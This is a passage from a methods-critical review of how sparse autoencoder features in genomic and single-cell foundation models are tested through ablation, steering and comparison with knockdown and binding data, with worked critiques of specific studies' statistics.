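An intervention also has to change the predictions in the expected way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studies SAEs on a small model with known features, some of which an SAE recovered with a precision of 1.00. The paper still treats this as a correlational result and then measures ablation specificity, which is the drop in the intended feature divided by the average absolute change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation affected its target about as much as it affected the other features on average.

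Kendiukhov applied a similar ratio to Geneformer and to scGPT, another model of gene activity in single cells. Depending on the layer, 29 to 59% of the SAE features in these models had top genes that shared an entry in a database of biological processes or gene interactions. Kendiukhov ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer and compared the change in the model's output for genes that fit the annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features exceeded 2.

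There are two reasons to think the ratio overstates how specific the features' effects are. First, Kendiukhov averages the changes before taking absolute values, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the annotated genes change by 0.1 and two other genes change by +0.5 and −0.49, the other genes average 0.005 and the ratio is 20, although each of them changed about five times as much as the annotated ones. The highest ratio in the study, 114.5, comes from dividing a change of 0.208 by an average of 0.002. A feature for cell division changed its annotated genes more than ten times as much, by 2.8, but its ratio was 7.6.

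The other reason is that a feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it fires most. Ablating the feature therefore changes the activations most at those genes, so the output is likely to change more there whatever the feature represents. Subtracting a random direction of equal length at the same positions would show how much of the ratio this explains.

Kendiukhov also replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction instead of subtracting the feature from the original activations. At layer 11, the reconstruction misses about 18% of the variance. Unless the comparison run also uses the reconstruction, the measured effect of the feature will include the effect of losing that variance.

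In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2. This is weak evidence about scGPT, because the original expression values had not been saved. Kendiukhov gave every gene the same value instead, so the input cells were unrealistic.

Adding a feature is the opposite test, and it can also mislead. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one learned direction pointed the opposite way from its true feature. The first version of the code therefore pushed the feature in the wrong direction, where a ReLU cut off the response, and recorded an effect of exactly zero. The model responded after the sign was corrected. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, notes that language model features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, and that choosing features by when they fire can miss the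 ones that produce a desired change.

*Hidden State Genomics* found a similar unevenness in Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model. The researchers compared sequences that bind cisplatin, a cancer drug that attaches to DNA, with sequences that don't. They edited features through the SAE's decoder and used a separate neural network to predict binding. Changing some suppressive features could eliminate the predictive signal, while the effects of features associated with binding built up as more of those features were present. Testing one feature at a time could therefore miss features that matter only in combination. Because a separate network predicted binding, a change in its output shows that the activations contain usable information about binding, but not that Nucleotide Transformer uses that information for its own predictions.

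Cisplatin mostly attaches where two Gs are adjacent, so base composition is a concern here too. A feature that detects runs of G could strongly and correctly affect predicted binding without being a motif in the usual sense.

An intervention can also succeed but explain only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* examines EpiBERT, which works with measurements of how open the DNA is along the genome. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal In Vitro vs. In Vivo Context in EPIBERT*, on the same experiments, explains that such models train mostly on cells grown in the laboratory, but researchers apply them to living tissue. The team therefore looked for features that respond differently to laboratory-grown cells and living tissue, using a t-statistic for each feature and a strict correction for the number of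 features tested. They found 57 such features in an early layer and 215 in a late one.

Ablating these features had a large effect. Steering EpiBERT's activations from one context towards the other closed 11.2% of the gap between its predictions for the two, about 4.5 times as much as random steering. The direction therefore affects the predictions, but most of the gap remains. The features also matched factors that define blood, liver and lymph cells, which fits a biological interpretation. However, laboratory and tissue samples can also differ in purity and data quality, and six samples are too few to separate these influences.

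### From the model to the cell

A model can use a feature that does not correspond to how cells work. For example, *Decode-gLM* traced the CMV enhancer feature to contaminated databases. The feature accurately reflects the training data, but not the genomes those data were supposed to contain.

Kendiukhov tested Geneformer's features against experiments that turned down one gene at a time in human cells. If features reflect regulation, turning down a transcription factor should mainly affect features for the genes it controls. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 significantly changed at least one feature. But knocking down a transcription factor changed features enriched for its known targets in only 3 of the 48 cases where the database listed targets.

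An SAE trained on several tissues raised the count from 3 to 5 of 48 factors, and Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer itself rather than the SAE. That conclusion may be too strong. None of the 5 factors was among the original 3. If each SAE's successes were random, there would be a 71% chance of no overlap, so most of them could be due to chance. The failures are also inconclusive, because each knockdown had only 20 cells and changed only 2.5 features on average, and the database lists only a fraction of each factor's targets. The experiment gives no good evidence that the features represent regulation, but it doesn't show that they don't.

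In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), Kendiukhov removes one feature at a time and records which features in later layers change. In the main Geneformer experiment, 52.4% of the feature pairs linked this way shared a biological annotation, compared with about 8.5% by chance. But Kendiukhov had chosen the features to remove because they were well annotated. With 20 features drawn at random from the annotated ones, the share was 21.5 to 26.3%, which is still well above chance but at most about half the original figure.

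These links describe the model, so to compare them with cells, Kendiukhov used them to predict which transcription factor controls which gene. Binding experiments supported about 77% of the predicted pairs, against 37.5% of all possible pairs. This enrichment is real, but part of it may arise because many factors bind near highly active genes. If features tend to involve such genes, almost any factor paired with them will have support. This is the gene-level version of the GC problem, and comparing each predicted target with genes that have the same number of binding factors would correct for it.

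The knockdown data were much less favourable. Each link predicts whether turning down one gene raises or lowers another. About 85% of the predictions were for a decrease, and 53 to 59% of the observed changes were decreases, so the two would often agree by accident. With 55% observed decreases, for instance, the expected agreement is

$$0.85 \times 0.55 + 0.15 \times 0.45 \approx 0.54$$

After correcting for this, the predictions were right only 0.03 percentage points more often than chance in one cell line and 0.35 in another. The links therefore partly match where proteins bind, but barely match what happens when a gene is turned down.

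Bacterial promoters allow a more direct comparison between a model's rule and the biological one. In *E. coli*, an AT-rich stretch can rescue a weak promoter, but only if it lies upstream of the sites that the cell's transcription machinery recognises. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) compares promoters that have this stretch in the right place with control sequences that have the same letters but the stretch in the wrong place. Five DNA models gave the correct version a higher probability in only 40 to 52% of cases, no better than guessing. A simple scoring rule based on PWMs and the required spacing ranked the correct version higher in 92% of cases.

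The models did respond to AT content. In the three models tested, raising AT content from 30 to 80% increased the log-probability of a sequence by 16 to 24 units, while moving the AT-rich stretch to the wrong place changed it by less than 1 unit. A feature for AT-rich DNA in such a model could correlate with these promoters and pass an ablation test without explaining why the promoters work.

The comparison is less fair to some models than to others. Caduceus, for example, was trained only on human DNA, so there is no reason to expect it to have learned the rules of bacterial promoters. Evo 2 was trained on many bacterial genomes and did no better, although Cheng and Zhang used the 1-billion-parameter version, not the larger one whose features Brixi and colleagues studied. The probability of a whole sequence is also an insensitive measure, because a model could represent the correct arrangement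 internally without this having much effect on the total.

Testing whether a feature reflects biology requires cases where competing explanations predict different results. For a binding motif, a researcher could swap two letters within a site, which keeps the GC content the same but should stop the protein from binding. If the feature stops firing, the model's predictions change, and binding also drops when measured in the laboratory, the results support a link between the feature, the predictions and binding at that site. Repeating the test at many sites, including some where the feature fires but the position weight matrix (PWM) score is low, would show whether the feature predicts binding better than the motif alone.
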